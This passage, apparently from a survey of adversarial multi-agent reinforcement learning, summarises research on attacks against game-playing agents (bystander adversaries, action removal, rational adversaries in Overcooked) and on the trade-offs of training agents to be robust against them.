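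An attacker may not need to take part in the victim's task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that neither fought nor cooperated with the victims. The bystanders received rewards when they estimated, from what they could see, that the victims had suffered damage or delays. They reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps. In simulated driving, they reduced success by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. Peng and colleagues report that existing defences did not stop the attack.

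### Uncertain rewards and transitions

Robust Markov games allow for errors in an agent's model of the game. Each agent considers a set of possible rewards and transition probabilities and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. A robust equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent does this, given the others' policies. It guarantees each agent at least its worst-case return if the real game is in the set and the other agents follow their equilibrium policies.

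Suppose the price equals a minus total output. Firm 1 knows that a is 12, but firm 2 knows only that a is between 10 and 12. The worst case for firm 2 is always a = 10, so its robust response to firm 1's output x₁ is (10 − x₁)/2. The firms settle at outputs of about 4.67 and 2.67, where firm 2 earns 12.4 instead of the 16 it would earn if it also knew a. An attacker caused the same outputs in an earlier example by falsifying firm 2's profit reports. If a were really 10 and firm 1 still produced 4.67, firm 2 would earn 7.1 with its robust response, compared with 6.1 if it assumed a was 12.

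To also protect against an opponent, the set would have to include every change in rewards and transitions the opponent could cause. Gleave and colleagues noted in 2019 that similar worst-case methods were practical only in simple environments.

Small changes to a game can defeat agents trained by self-play. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the victim's actions in simple poker variants and other games. In one family of poker games, removing actions the adversary chose did 2.2 times as much damage as removing actions at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. The victims did not recover with further training.

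### Self-sabotage and rational adversaries

Adversarial training usually rewards the adversary for lowering the victim's payoff. In a zero-sum game this is the same as raising its own, but in a general-sum game the adversary may learn to ruin the game for everyone. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. One of their examples is the following game, with the victim's payoff first and the adversary's last action named "Wreck" here:

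| | C | D | Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

A plain adversary always chooses Wreck. The victim then gets −1 from both of its actions, so it has nothing to learn.

The remedy is to require that the adversary's policy be a best response to at least one policy the victim could have. Wreck fails this test because C and D always give the adversary a higher reward. C and D pass because they are the best responses to A and B respectively. If the victim always plays A, the adversary can now choose D, which teaches the victim to play B more often. The victim can secure an average reward of 1.5 against any mixture of C and D by playing A a quarter of the time.

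Rational Policy Gradient enforces this requirement with an extra agent, the manipulator. The adversary trains with the manipulator as its partner and maximises only its own reward. The manipulator predicts the adversary's next updates, as LOLA does for its opponent, and changes its own play so that those updates make the adversary more harmful to the victim. The manipulator is used only during training.

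Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together. Two copies of a self-play agent scored 240. An adversary trained with the new method cut the score to 4.6 by walking anticlockwise around the kitchen, because the self-play agent expected its partner to walk clockwise. In another test, two agents that could not see each other had to collect coins of the same colour, for a reward of up to about 1:

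| Victim's training | Reward at the end of training | Lower reward under two rational attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training with a rational adversary | 0.93 | 0.84 |

In the last row, the adversary looked for situations where the victim did much worse than another agent would have, which ruled out situations where no agent could do well.

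The method has no convergence guarantee, and a rational adversary can still exploit the victim. In Chicken, staying on course is a best response to swerving, so it counts as rational. Lauffer and colleagues found that both plain and rational adversaries always stayed on course, and that the victim learned always to swerve, which avoids crashes but gives an attacker the outcome it would want.

### The price of robustness

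Equilibrium play does not take advantage of weak opponents. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads half the time averages 0 against an opponent who shows heads 80% of the time. If the player who wins when the coins match instead shows heads with probability p > ½, they earn an average of 0.6 × (2p − 1) a round against this opponent but could lose an average of 2p − 1 to one who exploits the change. At p = 0.6, they gain 0.12 a round and risk losing 0.2.

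Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, tried to limit this risk for simulated robots. Their agent builds a model of its opponent from ten recorded episodes, while keeping the model close to a varied set of opponents from earlier training. It then trains against the model. The researchers measured how well the agent did against the recorded opponent (adaptation) and against a second opponent that was learning to exploit it (robustness):

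| Training opponent | Adaptation, swimmer | Robustness, swimmer | Adaptation, ant | Robustness, ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded opponent itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Varied set only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model without the varied set | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Model kept close to the varied set | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The first two rows define the scale. The full method achieved at least half of the possible adaptation and kept most or all of the robustness, but Shen and How do not guarantee that this will hold against other opponents.

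Robustness does not always make an agent worse against ordinary opponents. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner lost more often to ordinary blockers, but Guo and colleagues' policies did better than self-play policies against independently trained opponents. In a penalty shoot-out, for example, one such opponent won 12% of games against Guo and colleagues' goalkeeper and 52% against the self-play goalkeeper.

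With a cooperative partner, caution can lower both players' payoffs. In the stag hunt, hunting hare guarantees 3, but with a partner who reliably hunts stag, it earns 1 less per round than hunting stag and reduces the partner's payoff from 4 to 0. Training with varied partners can avoid this if the partners cooperate in genuinely different ways. Lauffer and colleagues trained agents to work well with their usual partners and badly with others, which was meant to produce different styles of cooperation. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents trained this way scored 240 with their usual partner and about 1 with another, because they blocked the plate dispenser. When the training also required agents to act rationally, they scored 240 with both.
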